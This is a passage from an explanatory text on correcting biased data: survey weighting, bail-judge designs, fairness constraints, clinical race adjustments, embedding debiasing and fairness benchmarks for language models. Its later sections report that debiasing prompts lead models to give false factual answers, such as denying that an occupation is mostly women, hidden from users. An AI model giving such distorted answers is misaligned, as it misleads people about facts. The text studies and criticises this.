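The population figures needed to correct a sample most commonly come from a census. Suppose that 70% of the people who answer a vaccine survey are graduates, compared with 35% of the population, and that 70% of the graduates and 50% of the non-graduates who answer are vaccinated. The raw estimate is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the population instead gives 0.35 × 70% + 0.65 × 50% = 57%.

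Weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who don't. If vaccinated non-graduates are twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated ones, the true vaccination rate is 33% among non-graduates and 46% in the whole population. Weighting then removes 7 points of an 18-point error, and the weighted figure looks more trustworthy than it is.

In 2021, the Facebook survey weighted its answers by age and gender but not by education or race, so people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of the weighted sample but 39% of adults. Weighting by education would have helped, because these people were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Household Pulse survey did weight by education and race, and its vaccination estimate was still 14 points too high in May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and living in a rural area also affected both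 vaccination and willingness to answer. Census agencies aren't allowed to ask about politics, and there is no undisputed figure for partisanship among all adults that surveys could weight to.

Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's estimate at about the same time was 11 points too high. Most of the gap therefore came from who took part rather than from the choice of weights.

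A survey can also weight its answers to match the CDC's vaccination rate, as one run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC began to do in June 2021. That makes ρ zero for vaccination. The survey can no longer measure vaccination, because its vaccination rate now comes from the CDC, but its results on related subjects may improve.

### Lenient and strict judges

No census counts how many jailed defendants would have returned to court, which is the selective labels problem from the bail example. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses the fact that New York City assigns bail judges to cases almost at random. Each judge therefore sees roughly the same mix of defendants, but some judges release many more than others. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for all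 defendants.

No judge releases every defendant, so the economists extrapolate from the most lenient judges. Suppose that 18% of released defendants fail to return when judges release 70% of defendants, 22% when they release 80%, and 26% when they release 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 30% at a release rate of 100%.

Data from the most lenient judges narrows the range of possible true rates the most. Of all the defendants who came before judges with a 90% release rate, 23.4% were released and failed to return (26% of 90%). The 10% in jail could add from 0 to 10 points, so the true rate must be between 23.4% and 33.4%. With only the judges who release 70%, the range would be from 12.6% to 42.6%. The extrapolation narrows the range to one number by assuming that the trend continues among the defendants whom even lenient judges jail. The method also assumes that defendants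 are assigned to judges almost at random.

Arnold and colleagues do this separately for black and white defendants, so they can compare defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of that gap, or 62%, remain between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The rest comes from differences in misconduct risk, which judges must legally consider.

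But "misconduct" here includes being arrested for a new crime as well as missing court. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, black defendants will have a higher measured risk for the same behaviour, and some of the gap will seem justified when it isn't. Random assignment of judges fills in missing outcomes but doesn't correct a biased label. The economists acknowledge that over-policing could affect measured risk, which they hold fixed to isolate the effect of bail decisions. They report that their main finding holds under other definitions of misconduct.

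The same method can improve an algorithm. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, found that a conventional risk score, trained only on released defendants, rated black defendants 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The gap came from inputs such as earlier felony convictions, which were more common among black defendants even at the same level of misconduct potential. The new algorithm subtracts this excess from each input:

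adjusted input = recorded input − (average excess for black defendants with the same misconduct potential), if the defendant is black

It then learns to predict misconduct from the adjusted inputs, using the lenient judges to correct for the missing outcomes. This eliminated the 2.5-point gap and reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 12.1%. The researchers attribute the gain in accuracy to the correction for missing outcomes. Subtracting the excess alone might well have made the predictions less accurate.

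### Two lists of the same deaths

When nobody knows how many events are missing, a second incomplete list can help. Suppose that newspapers report 200 killings in a region, hospitals record 150, and 50 killings are on both lists. The hospitals have a quarter of the newspapers' killings. If they also have a quarter of all killings, the total is 150 × 4 = 600, although the two lists together contain only 300. The general formula is:

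estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both

The study of Indian suicides mentioned earlier estimated that newspapers covered 39% of them. Dividing the number of suicides the newspapers reported by 0.39 would give an estimate of the total.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event more or less likely to be on the other, which is often false. Suppose there are 1,000 killings, 400 in a city and 600 in the countryside, and that newspapers and hospitals each record half of the city's killings and a tenth of the rural ones. Each list will have 260 killings, with 106 on both, so the formula gives about 640. This estimate is too low because city killings are more likely than rural ones to be on both lists. Applying the formula to each area separately gives the correct totals of 400 for the city and 600 for the countryside.

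Estimating the total number of killings from the overlap between lists works only if researchers know what makes some killings easier to record than others. With a third list, they can detect some kinds of dependence between the first two. However many lists they use, they cannot detect killings that had no chance of being on any of them, such as those with no surviving witness and no body. They must also match entries correctly, because a killing recorded under two spellings of a name will look like two killings and make the total too high.

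### Asking the patient

The remedy for a wrong label is to measure something closer to the target quantity, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced cost with chronic conditions. For pain, the best available measure may be what patients report.

Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays using a scale developed decades ago on white British patients. Black Americans report considerably more knee pain than others with the same grade. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse. Another is that the grade doesn't reflect some of the damage visible on the X-ray.

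A neural network can separate these explanations if it learns to predict patients' own pain scores, instead of doctors' grades, from X-rays alone. In a group of Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, the standard grade accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between black patients and others, while the network's score accounted for 43%. Much of black patients' extra pain therefore corresponds to something visible in X-rays of the knee. The network did worse when its training images included no black patients.

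This approach assumes that a pain score means the same thing in each group, and that the network detects knee damage and not just the patient's race. Some evidence supports the second assumption, because the network's score also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race. But neither measure predicts an individual's pain well, and nobody knows which features of the X-ray the network uses.

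### When a fairness rule makes a program more accurate

When no better label exists, the outside information has to come from an assumption about the groups. Engineers often add a *fairness constraint*, a rule that a program must treat groups alike in some measurable way. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that such a constraint can make the program more accurate if the data are wrong. People usually expect it to reduce accuracy, since it can prevent the program from fitting its data as closely as possible.

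Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified. The records for group A are correct, but past assessors recorded 60% of the qualified applicants in group B as unqualified. The applications clearly distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones, but contain no sign of which qualified people the assessors misjudged. The training data therefore contains 500 similar applicants from group B, 200 labeled "qualified" and 300 labeled "unqualified". Accepting all 500 would contradict 300 records, while rejecting them would contradict only 200, so a program that fits the records will reject everyone in group B. It will be wrong about 500 of the 2,000 applicants, which is an accuracy of 75%.

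A constraint called *equal opportunity* requires the program to accept the same share of recorded-qualified applicants in each group. This share is the true-positive rate. To keep accepting all 500 qualified people in group A, the program must accept all 200 people in group B who are recorded as qualified, along with the 300 who look the same. Its decisions then conflict with 300 records instead of 200, but they are right for every applicant. Rejecting everyone in both groups would also satisfy the constraint, but would conflict with 700 records.

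Equal opportunity also works here if the groups really differ. If only 300 people in group B are qualified, and assessors again mislabelled 60% of them, the constraint leads the program to accept exactly those 300. *Demographic parity*, which requires equal selection rates, would cause errors. Accepting 500 people from each group means accepting 200 unqualified people in group B, and accepting 300 from each means rejecting 200 qualified people in group A. Any number in between also produces 200 errors.

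Blum and Stangl's theorem allows for people whose applications are misleading. Let η be the chance that even the best possible rule is wrong about someone, and r the share of people who are in group B. Qualified and unqualified members of group B stay in the data with probabilities β₊ and β₋, and ν is the chance that a qualified one who stays is mislabelled. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if both of these hold:

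(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

In the first example, r is 0.5, η is 0, ν is 0.6 and nobody is missing, so the two expressions equal 0.4 and 1. If η rises to 0.3, the first falls to −0.02 and the method fails. The best rule would then disagree with 720 records, while rejecting everyone in both groups would disagree with only 700. The method works best when group B is small, because mistakes about group A then make up more of the program's total error. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the method works however severe the bias is.

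The theorem also assumes that the data for group A are accurate, that the best rule accepts the same share of each group and is equally reliable in both, and that the bias affects qualified members of group B regardless of their other characteristics. The assumption of equal shares didn't matter in the example with 300 qualified people because none of the applications were misleading, but it matters when some are. Suppose that η is 0.1 and the best rule accepts 500 people from group A and 300 from group B. It accepts 90% of the qualified people in A (450 of 500) but only 79% of those in B (270 of 340). The best rule therefore violates equal opportunity, so the constraint excludes it.

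Nor can the records show whether the bias exists. Suppose that the assessors were right about group B, and the 300 people whom they recorded as unqualified really were unqualified despite their promising applications. The program would see exactly the same data:

| What the program does | Errors if 300 records in group B are wrong | Errors if every record is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the records (accepts nobody in group B) | 500 | 200 |
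| Applies equal opportunity (accepts 500 in group B) | 0 | 300 |

The constraint is a correction if the groups' true rates are equal and an overcorrection if they aren't. Blum and Stangl accept that their assumption of equal rates won't always be realistic, but they point to cases with independent evidence for it, such as crimes for which arrest rates differ widely between groups that offend at similar rates. The Oakland drug records are one such case, with the evidence coming from a health survey.

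*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that the method works in Blum and Stangl's setting exactly when both inequalities hold. It extends the result to cases where some people are harder to judge than others, and to any pattern of data if the program may decline to decide uncertain cases. It also gives conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule, though demographic parity fails in Blum and Stangl's example. If the same bias is applied to the data repeatedly, and each round also removes some of the unqualified members of group B, recovery eventually becomes impossible. The paper describes all these models of bias as too simple to represent real historical bias accurately. The theorem shows that a fairness constraint can improve accuracy, but an employer would still need evidence that its records are wrong in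 the way the theorem assumes.

### Family histories with gaps

A program can sometimes correct for unreliable records by using race directly. Doctors ask about relatives with cancer to decide whom to screen, but some patients don't know and others are never asked. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 American primary care patients and found that the amount of family history recorded differed by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language. A blank entry is weaker evidence that a patient has no relatives with cancer if nobody asked.

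Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested how this affects predictions of colorectal cancer, using data on 77,836 adults in the southern United States. Black participants developed the disease slightly more often over ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). But fewer of them reported a relative who'd had it (5.9% against 8.4%), and more said they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%).

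The researchers built one algorithm without race and another that included race and let the importance of family history differ by race. In the algorithm without race, a reported family history raised anyone's odds of cancer by 26%, a compromise between the other algorithm's figures of 80% for white participants and only 2% for black participants. Among people who reported no family history, black participants had 38% higher odds than white ones.

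Missing reports probably can't explain this whole difference. Suppose a family history raises black participants' odds by 80% too, and 20% of them have one but only 6% report it. About 15% of those who report no history would then have one, which would make that group's risk a little higher. But those who report a history would still have about 60% higher odds, well above 34%, the top of the range Zink and colleagues consider plausible. Some participants may also have reported relatives' cancers wrongly, or family history may predict less for other reasons. The researchers checked several alternatives, including income, education and insurance, and still consider underreporting an important part of the explanation. Whatever the cause, a tool that gives a reported history the same weight for everyone will estimate risk incorrectly.

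Including race improved accuracy only a little. Given one participant who developed cancer and one who didn't, the algorithm with race assigned the higher risk to the one who developed cancer 61.3% of the time, compared with 60.6% without race. Including race improved the average risk estimates more clearly, since the algorithm without it had underestimated risk for black participants and overestimated it for white ones.

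Using race can also do harm. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a formula for kidney function that raised black patients' results by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle. The adjustment made their kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. Zink and colleagues estimated their adjustment using data on who later developed cancer, and warn that this method wouldn't work if the outcome were badly recorded.

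In their data, including race in the algorithm directed more attention to black patients. Black participants made up 69% of the sample. They made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk when the algorithm included race, and 66.1% when it did not. A hospital that removed race to make its screening fairer would therefore have offered fewer screening places to black patients, the group with more cancer.

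## When debiasing removes true information

A hospital that drops race from a screening tool's inputs can see what it has removed. Engineers have also tried to remove associations from inside language software, where it is much harder to see what else they are removing. They began with *word embeddings*, which many programs used to represent meaning before today's large language models. An embedding gives each word a *vector*, a list of numbers that a program learns from the text surrounding that word in a corpus. Words that appear in similar surroundings, such as "doctor" and "surgeon", get similar vectors.

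In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) found that an embedding of web text contained associations that psychologists had already measured in people. Some were harmless, such as those about insects and flowers, while others, about race or gender, were troubling. They called a further group "veridical", or true, because it reflected how men and women are actually distributed across careers and first names. The more strongly the embedding associated an occupation with women, the more women tended to work in it.

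"Male nurse" is several times as common in text as "female nurse", because writers leave the usual gender unstated. Counting these phrases would therefore wrongly suggest that most nurses are men. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that the embedding still places "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male". A word's vector depends on everything that appears around it, so an embedding can overcome some reporting bias. Deleting the link between "nurse" and women therefore removes accurate information.

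Associations in an embedding can be false, because the corpus often doesn't mirror reality. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) makes this point and warns that studies of embedding bias usually rely on short word lists, and that many include no neutral words for comparison.

### Subtracting gender from a word

Word vectors can be added and subtracted. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". In an embedding of Google News articles, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that it is also roughly the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They used the embedding to generate 150 such analogies and asked ten people to judge each one. At least half of an analogy's judges considered it appropriate in 72 cases and stereotyped in 29.

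To find the part of the embedding that carries gender, they took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences point in roughly similar directions, and a standard statistical method finds the direction they have most in common. Call it g, a vector of length 1. The amount of gender in a word's vector w is w · g, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. *Neutralising* the word subtracts that amount of g and stretches what remains back to length 1:

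new w = (w − (w · g) × g) / length of (w − (w · g) × g)

Suppose word vectors had three numbers instead of 300 and the first measured gender, so that g is (1, 0, 0). If the vector w for "nurse" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), its gender component, w · g, is 0.6. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), which has a length of 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 gives (0, 0.8, 0.6). Real occupations have much smaller gender components, and their average absolute value across 327 occupations was 0.08.

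A second step, *equalising*, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along the gender direction. Every neutral word, such as "babysit", is then equally close to both. But equalising also removes the distinction that "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a softer version that keeps more of the original embedding and removes less of the bias.

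The method also needs a list of words to leave alone, such as "queen" and "father", which nobody wants to be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered only by stereotype, such as "sewing". The difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" put 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped words on the expected side. A word's position along that line is therefore almost no help in telling whether its gender comes from a definition or a stereotype, so people had to draw the distinction.

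Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a different direction in the embedding separates words gendered by definition from the rest. This is some evidence against Resnik's view that text gives a model no basis for telling the two apart. But this division doesn't separate facts that merely happen to be true from insulting stereotypes. Most nurses are women, but that isn't part of the meaning of "nurse", so the method deletes this fact along with the stereotypes.

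Whether the deletion does any harm depends on what the embedding is for. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine ranking the web pages of computer science students at one university, where the pages differ only in the students' names. An embedding that links computing with male names could rank John's page above Mary's. Both pages already say that the student studies computer science, so the share of men in the field adds nothing, and removing the association improves the ranking. But a company that uses an embedding to estimate how many nurses' uniforms to make in women's sizes would get a worse estimate if the association between nursing and women were removed.

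### What the subtraction leaves behind

Neutralising a word changes only one direction in its vector, so a program can still infer the word's gender association from the other numbers. In the invented example, let "receptionist" be (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and "captain" be (−0.6, 0.64, −0.48). Multiplying two vectors as before gives the similarity of the words, with a maximum of 1. Neutralising all three words lowers the similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist" only from 0.97 to 0.96, while "nurse" and "captain" remain far apart, at 0.28. A program can therefore still find "nurse" close to "receptionist" after it stops finding "nurse" close to "she".

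In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that this happens in real embeddings. They took the 500 words most strongly associated with men and the 500 most strongly associated with women, and used a program to sort them into two clusters without any gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender for 99.9% of words before debiasing and 92.5% after. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words, and it correctly predicted the original gender of 88.9% of 4,000 others, compared with 98.3% for the untreated embedding. With a second debiasing method, which tries to confine gender to a single number during training, the classifier was right 96.5% of the time.

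Some of what survived may not be bias. The words most associated with men included "rookie", "training camp", "teammates" and "knee surgery". A program could group these by their shared subject, sport, without using gender, and an engineer could not separate them without damaging what they mean. Gonen and Goldberg had first removed every word on the list of those gendered by definition, but "mums" and "breastfeeding" were still among the words most associated with women, so the list was incomplete. The experiments used the words most strongly associated with either gender, and ordinary words would probably be harder to classify.

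Even so, a direct comparison in the debiased embedding links nurses equally to women and men, although nurses are more often women. A program that sorts job applications can still learn to prefer the words that men use. Gonen and Goldberg consider such uses of the embedding the real danger, and regard the analogies as "party tricks". In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan, one of Caliskan's co-authors, instead proposed to stop trying to "sanitize or eliminate" biases, treat them as part of the language, and give machine-learning systems an explicit way to determine which ones are acceptable.

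### Diversity prompts and historical images

Developers of newer systems can try to debias them by adding a sentence to the user's request. Image generators tend to draw doctors as men and nurses as women, so researchers have tried adding an instruction to show people of different races and genders. Such an instruction applies equally to a picture of "a doctor", who could be anybody, and a picture of people who really existed.

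In February 2024, Google's Gemini became notorious for generating images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google apologised and paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. People later cited the episode in the American dispute over "truthful outputs". But a few pictures don't show how often such errors happen, or how much of the error comes from the debiasing instruction.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured both, using two other image generators because Gemini's was unavailable. The researchers compiled 756 groups of participants in historical events, 600 for testing race and 156 for testing gender. A language model proposed the events and groups, then searched Wikipedia and recorded which races or genders took part. Two volunteers checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct. The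 researchers then prompted OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the open model Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw each group, with and without a request for diversity, and used software to classify the faces.

One of their scores is the share of seven racial groups that a picture correctly includes or omits. If everyone in a historical group was white and the picture shows white, black and East Asian people, the picture is correct for five of the seven, or 71%. The table gives this score for DALL-E 3. The last column gives the average number of racial groups in a picture beyond the number that took part, converted from another of their measures. Paired figures are for two wordings of the request.

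| Prompt to DALL-E 3 | Right about which races took part | Surplus racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No request for diversity | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Request for diversity | 56.6% and 56.4% | 2.0 and 2.2 |
| Request for diversity, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% and 69.5% | 1.0 and 1.0 |

Wan and colleagues report that diversity requests reduced factual accuracy by an average of 11.03%. This figure appears to be relative to the original score, because DALL-E 3's accuracy scores for race and gender fell by about 7 to 9 percentage points. Stable Diffusion's scores fell less. One row of the gender results is identical for the two models, which is probably a mistake, so the race results are safer to rely on.

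As the first row shows, DALL-E 3 was wrong about a third of the time before anyone asked for diversity, and its pictures already showed too many racial groups. Asking for diversity made the pictures more diverse in 54.7% of the race cases, and in about a third of those, accuracy didn't fall. Some historical groups were racially mixed, and a generator that draws everyone alike gets those wrong.

In the repair, a language model reads Wikipedia passages about the people who took part and adds what it finds to the image generator's prompt. DALL-E 3 then became more accurate than it had been without any request for diversity. But the labels used for scoring came from the same kind of Wikipedia search, so the prompt came close to giving the generator the answers. The experiment shows that the generator can follow a historical fact in the prompt, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method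 would work for events that Wikipedia covers badly.

Wan and colleagues also tried telling the language model to think step by step without looking anything up. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for race but did little for gender. Even after correctly stating that only men took part in an event, the model could go on to plan how to change that. The models that chose Einstein when the question had ruled him out also failed to use a relevant fact they could state.

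### Errors in both directions

Removing diversity instructions doesn't guarantee accurate pictures. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) studied three open image generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0, using prompts that didn't mention diversity, such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". The prompts covered 100 activities and ten periods, and the generators produced 30,000 pictures.

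FLUX.1, one of the three models, drew too many men even for cooking, which the study's baseline treats as mostly women's work until the 20th century. It also drew too many women in scenes of education in the 17th and 18th centuries, when most students were men. All three models generally showed too many white people in earlier periods, but some subjects, including religion and farming, had surges of people who weren't white. The models also put headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. An automated check, which agreed with human judges 75% of the time, flagged anachronisms in a quarter of the 1930s pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, another of the three.

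The figures for race and gender are much less reliable than Wan and colleagues' labels, because they are GPT-4o's estimates of what mix of people would be plausible. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested its estimates against real statistics for education, farming and work, and found an average error of 4.6 percentage points. But those statistics cover gender and continents, not race, and go back only to the 19th century. The prompts also don't name a country. Most people listening to music in the 18th century lived in Asia, so whether a picture of a white listener is typical depends on which population it is supposed to represent. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić present their baseline as a way to find large discrepancies, not as a standard for how pictures of the past should look.

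The study still gives a reason to doubt that an image generator without diversity instructions shows the past as it was. The generator's defaults come from its training corpus, so removing the instructions brings back whatever that corpus over-represents.

### Tests that a model can pass by ignoring differences

Developers use fairness tests to decide whether debiasing has worked, so the design of those tests affects what gets removed. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 earlier tests for language models and reports that a model could do well on 32 of them by treating all groups identically. (The paper's table splits three tests into two parts each, which makes the count 32 of 40 parts, from 30 of the 37 tests.) A typical test changes the race or gender in a question and penalises the model if its answer changes.

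Treating men and women the same is sensible for a loan application but wrong for a question about military conscription, since the US draft applies only to men. Wang and colleagues therefore separate descriptive tests, with questions such as which of two countries has a higher percentage of Christians, from normative tests, with questions such as who should get a job. A *correlation* test measures an association without specifying whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it should be. A well-known example compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

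More than half of the tests were correlation tests. A lower score on such a test could mean that a model has dropped a stereotype or a fact about who does which job. Studies of generated personas avoid this problem only if they compare the personas with real figures, as the study of invented American workers did with labour statistics. None of the descriptive tests in the review required a model to recognise a difference between groups.

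Wang and colleagues then wrote eight tests of their own, four descriptive and four normative, with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In each test, half the questions have an answer that distinguishes between two groups. One question asks whether white or black workers were overrepresented among social and human service assistants in 2020. The answer is black workers, but when the same question offers white and Asian workers, the answer is neither.

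They score the results with two measures. Among the questions where a difference matters, let A be the number for which the model picks the right group, B the number for which it picks the other group, and C the number for which it says there's no difference. Among the questions where no difference matters, let D and E be the numbers for which it picks the first or second group anyway. Then:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

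contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

Suppose a model gets 600 of the first 1,000 questions right and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. Suppose a debiasing prompt then makes it more reluctant to name any group, so it gets only 300 right and wrongly picks a group 50 times. Its contextual awareness rises to 300/350, or 0.86, but its difference awareness falls to 0.3, slightly below the one third that random guessing gives on either measure. A researcher who reported only contextual awareness would call the prompt a success.

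Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had the best scores on popular older tests, at least 0.95 out of 1, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, which the researchers suspect depends more on post-training than on general ability.

They next added four debiasing prompts from earlier research to three of the larger models. One was "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, including on factual questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would overcorrect and answer that neither women nor men were.

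The wording of the prompts is partly to blame. The longest of the four states that it would be illegal to consider any protected characteristic, and instructs the model to answer as if they had all been deleted from the question. A model that follows this instruction can't say which gender is overrepresented, because it has to treat the question as if it didn't mention gender. That prompt was originally written for decisions about individuals, such as loans, where it makes sense. The models' errors under the shorter prompts are harder to excuse, since being "unbiased" ordinarily includes getting the facts right.

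Debiasing prompts didn't lower scores on the asylum questions as they did elsewhere. These questions ask which of two religious groups in a country could more reasonably claim persecution. Wang and colleagues guess that a model told to be less biased is more likely to grant asylum to one group than to refuse it to both. The correct answers are also less purely factual than those about jobs. A group counts as persecuted if at least two forms of government discrimination against it have the highest rating in a data set, and a different threshold would change some of the answers.

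The prompts had a much greater effect on the normative questions, where a change of answer isn't necessarily an error. On one of those tests, the correct answer is to support extra efforts to bring black Americans into well-paid occupations where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would fail it without getting any number wrong. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the tests whose values they share and not to average the eight scores.

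Wang and colleagues also tried telling models that treating groups fairly doesn't always mean treating them the same, but this didn't solve the problem. On the normative tests, the models recognised more of the differences that mattered but also invented more irrelevant ones. Results on the descriptive tests changed little. For factual questions, the researchers suggest having the model look up the answer, which worked for historical pictures.

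### Equal treatment as a shortcut

When a model wrongly answers that two groups don't differ, it may lack information about the difference, or it may have the information and not use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue for the second explanation. They think the model defaults to treating everyone the same because that is simpler than doing two hard things at once: working out whether group membership matters and deciding what follows from it. They compare this to people's habit, described by psychologists, of answering an easy question in place of a difficult one.

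Their method uses two prompts. In the first, they give the model two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, about equal liberty and about arranging inequalities to benefit the least advantaged. They then ask it to decide whether group membership is relevant and to answer with one word, "liberty" or "difference". In the second, they ask it to answer the original question using its own judgment. Zhang and colleagues tried this on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, using the four normative tests from Wang and colleagues. In 28 of the 40 combinations of model and test, the two-prompt method had the highest difference awareness of five methods.

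Ten of those 28 wins came from the affirmative action test, where the method's other scores are much less impressive. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's results on that test. The middle column can be calculated from the other two because the test has equal numbers of the two types of question.

| Method | Right where groups should be treated differently | Right where they should be treated alike | Right overall |
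|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 77% | 44% | 60% |
| Asked to answer again (average of three versions) | 25% | 91% | 58% |
| Two stages | 90% | 14% | 52% |
| Two stages, with the correct first answer supplied | 92% | 80% | 86% |

Two of the three versions in the second row told the model to avoid bias, and the third just repeated the question. These versions made the model far more likely to say that neither group needed extra help, while the two-stage method made it far less likely. Neither approach made it better at distinguishing the two types of question. With the two-stage method, the model came close to always recommending extra help for the underrepresented group, which would score 100% in the first column and 50% overall.

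The cause is in the first stage, where GPT-5.6 Luna answered "difference" for 97% of the affirmative-action questions, although it was the right answer for only half. Seven of the other nine models did so for at least 97%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut has moved from the second stage to the first instead of disappearing. Eight of the ten models using the method answered only 50% to 55% of the affirmative-action questions correctly. Across all four tests, the method's average rank for overall accuracy was slightly worse than that of a simpler method that shows the model one example of each type of question. The simpler method had an advantage because its examples came from the tests themselves.

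The last row of the table is the best evidence for their theory. Once told whether group membership matters, GPT-5.6 Luna usually gives the answer the test counts as correct. But deciding whether it matters is a large part of the ability in question, so the result shows only that the model can do the rest. On the two tests about harmful stereotypes and phrases, supplying the correct first answer instead of the wrong one made little difference. Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the wrong one on the test about phrases.

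Zhang and colleagues also looked inside seven of the models for units whose activity changed with the first-stage answer. Switching off the units linked to equal treatment made the models about 20 percentage points worse, on average, at questions that call for equal treatment. Switching off the same number of units at random made them less than half a point worse. In six of the seven models, the units for equal treatment were the more active ones in over 70% of cases when the model answered normally. This supports the claim that equal treatment is the default, but it doesn't show that a model which falls back on the default had the right answer available.

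All of these experiments used normative questions. Zhang and colleagues left out descriptive ones because a wrong answer could come from missing knowledge and so couldn't test their theory. Their work therefore can't explain why debiasing prompts reverse correct factual answers. Wang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the model keeps the knowledge. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that correctly names women without the debiasing prompt but names nobody with it still has whatever it used to get the answer right.

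A prompt does less lasting damage than Bolukbasi and colleagues' subtraction, which permanently changes the numbers, because asking again without the prompt would bring the correct answer back. But developers often put such instructions where users can't see them, and a person who reads that neither women nor men are overrepresented in a job can't tell that the model would have answered differently without the instruction.

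## Tests for telling a correction from a distortion

Someone who doubts a model's answer about who does a particular job can check it against labour statistics. Where good statistics exist, that is usually enough to tell a correction from an overcorrection. But much of the argument about debiasing concerns things nobody has measured, such as talent, or how many jailed defendants would have committed a crime if released. Researchers have proposed two other approaches for such cases. One is to state an assumption about how the groups really compare and work out what follows from it. The other is to keep the estimate as accurate as possible and address any concern about fairness in the decision that uses it.

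### Comparing with an independent measurement

The procedure is to write down the target quantity, including its population and date, find a reference figure, and compare the error before and after the change. The change is a correction if:

|new answer − reference figure| < |old answer − reference figure|

It is an overcorrection if the inequality runs the other way.

Suppose an image generator shows women in 2% of its pictures of chief executives, and an engineer raises this to 20%. Women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, so if the pictures are meant to represent that group, the change increases the error from 3 points to 15. But if they are meant to represent the heads of all American companies, and women run 25% of those (an invented figure), the same change cuts the error from 23 points to 5. The prompt "a CEO" doesn't specify either population, so somebody has to choose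 one before looking at the results. Otherwise, people who like the change will pick the population that makes it look like a correction.

The comparison also has to cover each group separately. A formula that is 4 points too high for one group and 4 points too low for another of equal size has an average error of zero.

This approach fails if there is no reference figure, as with the number of women who could run a large company. It also fails, less obviously, if the reference figure has the same fault as the corpus. Suppose a police department checks a program trained on arrests against court convictions. Police have to catch people before a court can convict them, so both sets of records miss drug use that no officer saw, and the program will look accurate. The health survey was a useful check on Oakland's drug arrests because it didn't depend on the police. A language model is also a poor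 reference for another, because both have probably learned from much of the same web text.

### Assuming how the groups compare

People often substitute an assumption for a missing reference figure, sometimes without noticing. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian set out to make these assumptions explicit. They distinguish a *construct*, the property a decision-maker would ideally use, from its observed measure. For example, a college might want students with grit but have only applicants' answers to a survey about grit. A program has only the observed measure, so whether its decisions are fair depends on how that measure relates to the construct.

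Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions about this. "What you see is what you get" means that the measure preserves the differences between people. For any two people, p and q:

|difference between p and q in the construct − difference between p and q in the measure| ≤ ε

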